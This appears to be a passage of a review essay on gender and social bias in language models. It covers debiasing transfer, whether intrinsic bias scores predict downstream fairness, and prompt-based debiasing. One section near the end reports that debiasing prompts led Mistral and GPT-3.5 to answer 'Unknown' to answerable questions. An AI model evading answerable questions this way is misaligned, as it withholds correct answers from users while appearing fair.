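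In a separate test of how much gender information the debiased models retained, Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words. They then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. The classifier identified the stereotypical gender 78% of the time in the original BERT, 76% after SentenceDebias, 75% after CDA and 62% after context debiasing. SentenceDebias made the classifier much less confident, but a downstream classifier could still learn to amplify the faint signal that remained.

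### An adversary during pre-training

In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) moved adversarial training earlier, to the pre-training stage. They continued training BERT to predict hidden words, using the first sentences of biographies, while training an adversary to predict the subject's gender. They froze the first ten layers, so only the last few changed. Training took about 18 hours on one modest graphics processor. As a control, they gave another copy of BERT the same extra training without an adversary.

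They first had each model complete sentences about women and men, then compared the sentiment of the completions. The gender difference in how often the text expressed positive regard for its subject had a z-score of 4.2 for the original BERT, 4.3 for the control, and 0.6 and 2.3 for two debiased versions. A z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, but it shows how certain a difference is, not how large it is. Results on the other three measures were less uniform. Perplexity was 9.8 and 10.0 for the debiased versions, 9.7 for the control and 14.1 for the original, so the adversary itself did little harm to language modelling.

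The benefit carried over to occupation classification, where the debiased models had smaller TPR gaps than the original and the control but lower accuracy. Much of the lost accuracy came from protecting the debiased layers during fine-tuning. Ernst and colleagues normally froze ten of BERT's layers, but this left the debiased layers free to change, so they froze more layers in some of the debiased models. Freezing more layers in the other models did not generally improve the balance between fairness and accuracy, which suggests that the adversary had some effect of its own. Even so, balancing the task data by discarding examples gave the best trade-off in their comparison. The debiasing and the classification also used different parts of the same dataset, so the mitigation did not have to carry over to a very different setting.

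### Mitigation during or after the second task

Later methods avoid the risk of overwriting the mitigation by applying it while the model learns the new task. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, train a shared encoder on two tasks at once and apply a fairness penalty only to the task that has demographic labels. They report that the other task becomes fairer too. This approach requires the second task's developers to have access to the first task's data.

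*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small add-on weights to debias the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, then attached them to the versions already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The stereotype score on StereoSet, where 50% is ideal, fell from 65.2% to 53.6% for Mistral and from 66.0% to 50.8% for Llama, with almost no loss on other tasks. Liu and colleagues infer that models fine-tuned from a debiased base model will also be essentially unbiased, but their experiment does not test this because they added the debiasing after fine-tuning. *GRADIEND* (2025) compared debiasing before and after fine-tuning on a small pronoun task and found that GPT-2 lost the effect when fine-tuning came last. Both studies measured intrinsic bias.

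Fine-tuning a language model cannot overwrite mitigation that sits outside it. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trained a separate model once to score the fairness of a language model's reasoning. Using this scoring model to guide Llama-3.2-3B's decisions narrowed gaps between groups in three kinds of task and for four protected attributes, without lowering accuracy.

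### What separates carry-over from failure

The kind of bias seems to matter most. A hate speech classifier can learn from context whether "Muslim" appears in an insult instead of relying on the word itself. In the biographies, fine-tuning rewards the model for using gender again. This would explain why mitigation carried over better between two hate speech websites than between two halves of the biographies, even though the halves were more alike than the websites.

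Mitigation of the same kind of bias generally carries over better between more similar tasks. The penalty lowered template bias by 7.7 when the model was transferred from one half of Gab to the other, but by only 1.8 when it was transferred from Stormfront to Gab. Dialect bias is an exception. Its mitigation transferred between two different collections of tweets but not between halves of one collection, where the transferred models flagged more harmless tweets than the ordinary model did. Jin and colleagues call this result intriguing but do not explain it.

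Whether mitigation carries over also depends on what it changes. Explanation regularization limits how much a group word affects a prediction, while CDA and context debiasing weaken word associations that the later task may never use. Explanation regularization is therefore more likely to help on a similar task. But no experiment here compares the two approaches with the same model and data, and the models trained with explanation regularization also had the advantage of extra labelled examples from a related task.

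Reducing bias on one task is not enough if the change is mostly in the task head, because the second round of fine-tuning discards the head. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap was 0.32, compared with 0.76 without balancing. When they retrained only the classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70. In coreference resolution, training on gender-swapped copies cut the F1 difference from 6.6 to 2.3, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 3.7. Training on the swapped copies had also made gender harder to extract from the encoder, whereas balancing the biographies had left most of the gender information there.

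## Whether lower bias scores predict fairer applications

When Orgad and colleagues balanced the biographies by gender, the classifier looked much fairer, but most of the gender information stayed in the encoder. A developer who wants to reuse such an encoder needs a test that detects this information before building an application on it. Intrinsic bias scores are supposed to provide that test, and people use them to support two different claims.

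The predictive claim is that developers can use bias scores to pick the model that will give the fairest application. The causal claim is that lowering a model's score makes the applications built on it fairer. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, models trained on more stereotyped text might have higher scores and also produce less fair classifiers. The scores would then rank the models correctly, but a debiasing method could still lower a model's score by changing a part of its vectors that no classifier uses, without making any application fairer. Conversely, lowering the score might make every application slightly fairer, but larger differences between models, such as their size or training data, could outweigh this effect when the models are compared.

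### The Word Embedding Association Test

Most of the early evidence concerns WEAT. It uses two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which equals their dot product when both have length 1. Researchers usually report the effect size:

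d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose "salary" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.20 to the female words, so its association is 0.10. Suppose also that the association is 0.06 for "office", −0.04 for "home" and −0.08 for "wedding". The career words then average 0.08 and the family words −0.06. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.073, so d = 0.14 / 0.073 = 1.92. The maximum value of d is 2, and a value of 0 means that the career and family words lean equally towards the male words on average.

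Because of the division, the effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are. If a debiasing method halved all four associations, d would still be 1.92.

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT in 2017 to show that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists find in people. Other researchers then used it to measure progress in debiasing. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 papers from 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of none that had checked whether a lower score meant a fairer application.

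### Making embeddings more biased as well as less

To check this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed embeddings with a wide range of bias scores, so they increased bias as well as reducing it. One method removed less than 5% of the training text, dropping some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce bias or some like "He was a talented housekeeper" to increase it. The other method, Attract-Repel, adjusted the vectors after training. To reduce bias, it pulled pairs such as "she" and "analyst" together and pushed pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart, and it did the reverse to increase bias. The researchers avoided hard debiasing because it leaves words with the same stereotype clustered together, so they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing downstream bias.

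They froze each altered embedding and trained a standard program on it. For coreference resolution in English, they tested the program on WinoBias, a set of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences like the one about the physician and the secretary. The other task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They measured downstream bias as gaps in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

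Spanish required new word lists. In a literal translation of WEAT, almost all the nouns for science and art are grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The researchers therefore balanced the lists, for example by including both "científico" and "científica". They also wrote a test that compares names common among migrants with other names.

The table shows where they found a correlation between WEAT and downstream bias. They ran each test with Word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters in it.

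| Task and bias | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Word2vec, precision and recall | none |
| Hate speech, English, gender | recall, when they moved the vectors | recall, when they changed the text |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | none | precision, fastText |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | recall, fastText, when they changed the text | precision, Word2vec |

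Most conditions showed no correlation between bias scores and the fairness of applications. The clearest positive result, for coreference with Word2vec, was only moderate. The researchers think the positive result for migrants is probably noise because they had fewer data points in Spanish.

Each experiment compares embeddings made by altering the same original, so the results mainly test the causal claim that lowering a bias score makes an application fairer. The English hate speech results are the strongest evidence against this claim, because the effect depended on how the researchers lowered the WEAT score. A lower score came with a smaller recall gap when they adjusted the word vectors, but with a larger one when they changed the training text.

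### Using the same words in both tests

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of test had measured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematical words are closer to male words than artistic words are. WinoBias tests whether a program expects a physician to be a man. An embedding could easily have one of these biases without the other.

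They repeated the English experiments with WEAT word lists taken from the downstream tests. For coreference, the target words were the occupations in WinoBias and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information to find words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about each gender, then chose from these by hand. They added a test of racial bias, which compared tweets that a language model classified as white or African American English. Varying the strength of the alterations gave them 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as in the original study.

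The table shows rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the F1 gap.

| Downstream test | Word2vec, matched words | Word2vec, standard WEAT words | fastText, matched words | fastText, standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, harder sentences | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| WinoBias, easier sentences | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
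| Hate speech, race | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

WEAT predicted bias in coreference very well with matched words but had no predictive power with the standard words. A second intrinsic measure trains a small classifier on the attribute words and applies it to the target words. With matched words, its correlations with bias in coreference were 0.56 to 0.67.

This is good evidence for the causal claim in a narrow setting. In the successful condition, Katô and Miyao matched both the words they altered and the words they scored to the task. They moved words such as "physician" and "secretary" relative to "he" and "she", then tested a program on sentences about physicians and secretaries. In the unsuccessful condition, they moved words related to careers, mathematics and art. The difference between the columns therefore shows that changing the words a task depends on changes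 the bias in that task. It doesn't show that the standard WEAT score would have missed such a change.

Embeddings with a WEAT effect size of zero, a perfect score, still produced an F1 difference of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

The hate speech results stayed weak even with matched words. F1 may be a poor measure here, because a classifier that associates a group with hatefulness should catch more hateful tweets about that group but also flag more harmless ones, and these effects partly cancel out in F1. When precision and recall are considered separately, the correlations have the expected signs, but the largest is only 0.33 and the others are not statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in kind. In WinoBias, a model matches a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a tweet can contain a hateful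 word without being hate speech.

*The Birth of Bias* (2022) further supports the causal claim. It found that changing the gender bias in a recurrent language model's input embeddings changed downstream bias.

### Comparing models that nobody has debiased

The predictive claim matters most to developers who choose between published models. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 such models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers had not debiased any of them, so the results are not evidence for or against the causal claim.

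The researchers calculated how much each bias score varied across groups, such as Asian, Black and white people, and correlated the variation in intrinsic scores with the variation in downstream scores. One intrinsic measure was CEAT, which applies WEAT to the vectors of words in real sentences. Another measured how much mentioning a group raises the probability of a pleasant or unpleasant word. The downstream tests covered toxicity detection, hate speech detection and generated text. Of the 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment, 11 were positive and 13 negative, and they ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. StereoSet's correlations with stereotypes in generated text were between −0.32 and 0.10.

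Matching the measures helped here too, but unevenly. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. These correlations use at most 12 models because the researchers excluded seven as unsuitable for the text generation tests. Comparing StereoSet and generated text only for racial groups that appeared in both raised one correlation from −0.18 to 0.08 and another from −0.08 to 0.19, but neither is significant.

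Intrinsic measures also disagree with one another, which limits how well any of them can predict fairness in applications. SEAT, for example, inserts words into template sentences that are supposed to add no meaning of their own, such as "There is the nurse" and "The nurse is there". Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions and scored the bias of each set with several versions of SEAT. If the versions measured the same bias, they would rank the sets in the same order. But the scores from those two templates had a slightly negative correlation when the researchers used BERT's vector for the whole sentence. Using the vector of the inserted word gave more consistent results across templates.

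Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on Bias in Bios and compared the models' fairness gaps with their intrinsic scores. In the published version of the paper, they conclude that there is "no tangible evidence" of a relation. The first version reported a strong correlation between the gaps and one variant of SEAT. Five models are too few to settle the matter, because a correlation over five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

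### Scores before and after debiasing

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko and colleagues tested both claims on the same models. On the biographies and the entailment task, debiasing lowered the intrinsic scores but tended to increase downstream bias, contrary to the causal claim.

To test the predictive claim, they ranked 28 models (the seven originals and three debiased versions of each) by three intrinsic scores and three downstream ones, then compared each intrinsic ranking with each downstream ranking using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Only two of the nine values were significant. The largest, 0.53, was between StereoSet and the sentence-similarity task, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 76% of pairs. For the biographies, all three values were slightly negative, between −0.20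 and −0.02.

When Kaneko and colleagues repeated the intrinsic tests on the fine-tuned models, only one of the nine values was significant, and it had fallen from 0.53 to 0.38. One might have expected a better match after fine-tuning, because the models had by then absorbed the biases of the task data.

They distinguish two ways in which fine-tuning data can restore bias. The text may express a stereotype, or harmless text may carry a biased label, as when an annotator decides that "A nurse is walking" entails "A woman is walking". As a rough measure of bias in the text, they counted gendered words. Male words outnumbered female ones by 1.6 to 1 in the similarity data, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 2.5 to 1 in the entailment data. The number of models that became more biased after debiasing increased in the same order. The number of training examples did too, so these three tasks can't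 show whether the imbalance or the amount of fine-tuning matters.

Steed and colleagues had found something similar by comparing occupations instead of models. In their regression, upstream bias barely predicted bias on the biography task once they accounted for the fine-tuning data.

### A probe that exposes superficial debiasing

Orgad and colleagues took the reverse approach, first making classifiers fairer by changing the fine-tuning data and then looking for changes inside the model. Their intrinsic measure, compression, uses a probe that predicts gender from the model's vectors. They trained the probe on gradually larger parts of the data and counted the bits needed to record everyone's gender using its predictions. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a higher value means that gender is easier to extract.

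The table shows the researchers' results for RoBERTa on the biographies. The last two columns give the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its true positive rate gap (TPR gap), before and after they froze the encoder and retrained the output layer on the original data.

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
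| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Compression barely fell when the researchers removed examples, so it showed remaining bias that the TPR gap did not. Repeating examples doubled compression, and that model had the highest correlation after retraining. CEAT scores differed little across the four models.

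Another experiment shows that such fairness can be superficial. The researchers trained only an output layer on balanced data and left the pre-trained RoBERTa encoder unchanged, yet the correlation was just 0.15.

Across training runs, compression explained 5% of the variation in the sum of the TPR gaps before retraining and 45% afterwards. In coreference, it explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap before retraining and 71% afterwards. CEAT explained 25% before and 0.5% afterwards. The figures after retraining matter more to developers who reuse an encoder. But each task had only four kinds of training data, with many runs of each, so the percentages are based on fewer independent comparisons than there were runs.

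These results support the predictive claim among versions of one model, but they do not establish the causal claim because the researchers changed the training data, not compression itself. Earlier, Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to testing the causal claim by using a projection to hide gender in fine-tuned BERT, which barely changed the TPR gap.

### How the choice of test data changes the answer

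How well compression predicted fairness also depended on the dataset used to measure compression. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) compared compression in the models fine-tuned on biographies with another downstream measure, whether a predicted occupation is equally trustworthy for women and men. Compression explained 56.7% of the variation in this downstream measure (r² = 0.567) when measured on the biographies, but 2.5% (r² = 0.025) when measured on WinoBias sentences with the same models.

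This removes much of the practical appeal of an intrinsic score. A developer needs texts from the task, labelled by gender, to get a reliable compression score. If they also have the correct answers, they can measure the downstream gap directly. Compression remains useful for checking whether an apparently fair model still contains bias that a new output layer could bring back.

Downstream measures also depend on the test data. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original biographies and on a version with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its TPR gap was 0.78 on the original data and 0.75 on the balanced data, but the correlation with the precision gap went from 0.71 to −0.89. Precision depends on how many true members of an occupation the test set contains. Most nurses in the original data are women,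 so a woman whom the classifier labels a nurse usually is one. When the numbers of female and male nurses are equal, the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses leads to more mistakes. An intrinsic score that predicted the precision gap on one test set would therefore predict the wrong direction on the other.

Few studies report enough measures to reveal such reversals. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that about a third reported only intrinsic measures. Most of the rest used no more than three downstream measures.

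### Social status and decisions in models of 2026

Most of the experiments so far trained a program on top of a model or its vectors. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether bias scores predict fairness in eight language models that make decisions from a prompt. The study compares ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite of Santiago to ten common surnames and ten rare ones. The rare surnames are included because elite surnames also tend to be unusual.

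To measure association, X gave each model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 percentage points among possible answers about the prestige of the person's university and the type of school they attended. To measure decisions, X wrote 192 fictional profiles for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored the same profile with an elite surname, a common one or no name. The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames, with the decision effect in standard deviations of the scores.

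| Model | Association, in percentage points | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

The models with the strongest associations scored elite and common surnames almost identically. For five of the eight models, X concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, a limit chosen in advance. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to conclude this, and the small advantage Llama gave elite surnames was borderline.

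Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relation remains possible. This figure uses raw score differences. The standardised effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. A finer comparison, over 80 combinations of model and surname pair, gave 0.07 (p = 0.57).

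The study shows clearly that a strong association can exist without affecting decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether association predicts discrimination when discrimination occurs, because most of these models hardly discriminated by surname, leaving little variation to predict. The profiles gave explicit evidence on four criteria, and less structured decisions might produce larger gaps, although removing the scoring weights revealed no reliable effect. In the résumé experiment by Karvonen and Marks, racial gaps appeared or grew when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. X also didn't debias any model, so the results do not show whether weakening an association would make decisions fairer where surnames do affect them.

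## Whether bias persists when a model is prompted instead of fine-tuned

Unlike most of the earlier experiments, X's surname study used prompting. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't overwrite what the model learned in pre-training or undo the changes made by a debiasing method. Both bias and the effects of debiasing might therefore carry over more directly to a prompted application than to a fine-tuned one.

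A prompt can alter a model's behaviour because the model computes each new word from all the text before it. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and a question. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from these examples.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning compared

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same eight LaMini models, which have 61 to 256 million parameters and learned to follow instructions from data produced by larger models. They scored each model's gender bias with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and MBE, a test that compares the probabilities of sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". They then measured downstream bias in question answering, entailment and coreference,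 both after fine-tuning the models on each task and with 16 solved examples in the prompt instead.

The table shows the correlations between intrinsic and downstream bias across the eight models.

| Downstream task | Adaptation | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | MBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Question answering | Prompted | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Entailment | Fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
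| Entailment | Prompted | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Coreference | Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Coreference | Prompted | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

All nine correlations are higher with prompting than with fine-tuning, but they are still weak. At the highest, 0.44, StereoSet explains 19% of the variation in downstream bias. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the nine is significant. The nine increases also come from the same eight models, so they aren't independent evidence.

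Kaneko and colleagues also compared how much accuracy models lose when they are debiased by retraining and by prompting. The retraining methods, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and context debiasing, changed the models' weights. The prompting methods were an instruction not to rely on stereotypes and a set of examples that contradict them. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose versions of the retrained models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the prompted models' scores. The retrained models still lost more accuracy than the prompted ones.

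The probable reason is that prompts change a model less than retraining does. The cosine similarity between the model's final vectors before and after debiasing was 0.73 to 0.87 with prompts and 0.51 to 0.66 with retraining. This favours debiasing through prompts over retraining, but it doesn't show how fair a model with debiased weights would be when prompted.

### The same model before and after prompting

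An early version of *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, 2024) reported much higher correlations, of at least 0.94 on coreference. The correlations were still at least 0.92 when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

Sivakumar and colleagues extended this to more prompts and more social groups. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the 3,160 coreference sentences of WinoBias. For each occupation, they calculated

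selection bias = (how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male) − (how often it picks it when the pronoun is female)

If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of sentences with "he" and 80% of those with "she", its selection bias for nurses is −50 points. The researchers first measured this bias from the model's ordinary text predictions and treated the result as intrinsic bias. They then measured it again with multiple-choice prompts that offered both occupations and "Unknown". The table shows the average absolute bias over 40 occupations and the correlation between the prompted and intrinsic scores.

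| Model | Intrinsic bias | Zero-shot bias | Few-shot bias | Zero-shot correlation | Few-shot correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | – | 29.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The paper's zero-shot bias and accuracy figures for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column. This is probably a copying error, so the table omits Mistral's zero-shot bias.

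The pattern of bias persisted under prompting, as the correlations show, but its size often changed. Prompting more than halved the bias of Llama 3 70B, and the correlation was still 0.94 because correlation is unaffected by changes of scale. In Llama 3 8B, bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 94.9% on sentences where grammar determines the answer. On sentences where it doesn't, bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. A clear question seems to help the model use grammatical cues, but without them it relies on stereotypes.

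The two measurements also use the same weights, sentences, occupations and formula. Sivakumar and colleagues matched them deliberately, because mismatched measures could explain the weak correlations in earlier studies. But this makes the comparison closer to a test of whether rewording a question changes the answers than of whether a general stereotype score predicts bias in a different application.

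Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, hardly changed the pattern either. Across occupations, the intrinsic scores of the original and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, so changing a model's weights is evidently not enough to erase a bias.

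Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering gave a correlation of 0.98. The paper's text describes this method as fairer than ordinary prompting, but its table shows a higher average bias (34.4 compared with 27.8) and lower accuracy.

### Age, religion and other groups

To measure other kinds of bias, Sivakumar and colleagues used a version of BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Its questions describe two people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them was rude. Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions that contain enough information to answer, and compared how often it chose each group when the question was unflattering and when it was flattering.

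| Trait | Zero-shot correlation with intrinsic bias | Few-shot correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

These figures are weaker evidence than the ones for occupations. Age has only two groups, old and not old, and a straight line fits any two points. Even with the noise added by repeating the test five times, a correlation near 1 shows little more than that the same group fared worse both times. The researchers also reported only the traits with statistically significant results, which may make transfer look more general than it is. Race, one of BBQ's main categories, is missing.

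### Changing the examples in the prompt

Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved coreference examples. Some sets followed gender stereotypes, some contradicted them, and some mixed the two with ambiguous sentences whose correct answer was "Unknown".

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Average selection bias | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 27.8 | 0.98 |
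| 100 stereotypical | 96.9% | 30.6 | 0.97 |
| 100 anti-stereotypical | 90.5% | 20.6 | 0.92 |
| 100 mixed | 83.1% | 18.3 | 0.91 |

The mixed examples reduced bias the most in this comparison but lowered accuracy by 12 points. They may have taught the model to answer "Unknown" too often, which would lower both figures, because a model that picks neither occupation can't favour one. The lowest bias, 15.1, came from 100 anti-stereotypical examples that featured the model's most biased occupations more often. On sentences with a clear answer, these examples reversed many of the model's biases, yet the overall correlation was still 0.91.

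The examples did not have to mention the tested occupations to reduce bias. With 100 anti-stereotypical examples about other jobs, the bias was 16.8, so the model seems to have learned something more general than corrections for specific occupations.

### Prompts designed to reduce bias

Sivakumar and colleagues tested several debiasing prompts. Two come from *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024). In one, the model explains which answers rely on stereotypes before it responds, and in the other, it is told to answer again without bias. A third prompt gives the model a fair-minded role and has it reflect on its answer. A "causality-based" prompt poses the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. Sivakumar and colleagues' own method puts a reversed stereotype, such as "most flutists are men", before the question.

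The table shows results without solved examples.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: bias | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Llama 3 70B: accuracy | Llama 3 70B: bias | Llama 3 70B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 94.9% | 27.8 | 0.98 | 98.0% | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| Instruction to be fair | 94.2% | 25.8 | 0.96 | 95.8% | 11.8 | 0.94 |
| Explain stereotypes first | 94.0% | 29.0 | 0.97 | 98.3% | 9.0 | 0.92 |
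| Answer again | 93.6% | 29.6 | 0.97 | 98.2% | 10.6 | 0.95 |
| Role and reflection | 93.8% | 28.6 | 0.96 | 95.8% | 9.9 | 0.92 |
| Causality-based | 90.3% | 5.7 | 0.69 | 98.3% | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 96.0% | 9.3 | −0.47 | 95.1% | 18.1 | −0.74 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 87.9% | 18.1 | −0.62 | 91.4% | 29.0 | −0.80 |

Fairness instructions and self-review made little difference to the bias. The causality-based prompt cut it by 80% in the smaller Llama and 39% in the larger one. In Falcon, the same prompt lowered the bias from 28.2 to 18.0, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 77.1%.

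Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt consistently reduced bias transfer, but they define bias transfer by the correlation, which is a poor measure of success. In Llama 3 70B, the causality-based prompt reduced bias without reducing accuracy, yet it counts as a failure because the correlation stayed high. Reversed stereotypes led the model to adopt the opposite stereotypes, which made the correlation strongly negative, and the "all" version tripled the bias.

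Self-review was more harmful on BBQ, where Llama 3 8B's accuracy with the role and reflection prompt fell from 92.1% to 53.6% on questions about sexual orientation and from 94.0% to 72.7% on questions about socio-economic status.

### Avoiding bias by avoiding an answer

One reason for such losses is that a model warned about bias may avoid giving a definite answer. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by separating BBQ's answerable questions, which state who did what, from its ambiguous ones, which give too little information. "Unknown" is correct only for the ambiguous questions.

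| Model and prompt | Ambiguous: correct | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no debiasing | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B, debiasing phrase added | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step debiasing | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no debiasing | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, debiasing phrase added | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step debiasing | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

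The debiasing phrase made Mistral look much fairer on ambiguous questions and almost useless on answerable ones. BBQ's usual bias score can miss this. For answerable questions, the score is

bias score = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "Unknown") − 1

A model that answers "Unknown" 98 times out of 100 and splits the other two answers evenly gets a perfect bias score of zero. Mistral's bias score improved from 4.7% to 3.1% while its accuracy fell by 60 points. Removing the "Unknown" option made the loss smaller, but Mistral's accuracy on answerable questions still fell from 87.8% without debiasing to about 66% with either debiasing prompt. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* had tested its prompts only on ambiguous questions, where this loss can't be seen.

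Yang and colleagues saw the same evasion in Llama 3 and 3.1. Studies from 2026 found mixed results when models reviewed their own answers. *Self-Debias* (2026), which presents a different method from the 2021 one of that name, found that simply asking Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself lowered its average score on bias and reasoning tests by 9.5 points. Self-correction helped after the researchers trained the model to do it. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) guided models through revisions based on psychological techniques for reducing prejudice. Their two best approaches were this guided revision without extra training and the same revision combined with training, so specific guidance may work where a general request to be less biased fails.

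A method that reduces bias on a benchmark may also fail with a realistic prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, anti-bias warnings worked until the prompts included details about the employer.

### When changing fewer weights lets less bias through

Ladhak and colleagues found that BART inserted wrong nationalities into summaries less often when fine-tuning changed fewer of its weights. This is the opposite of what one might expect if bias persists under prompting because the weights stay the same.

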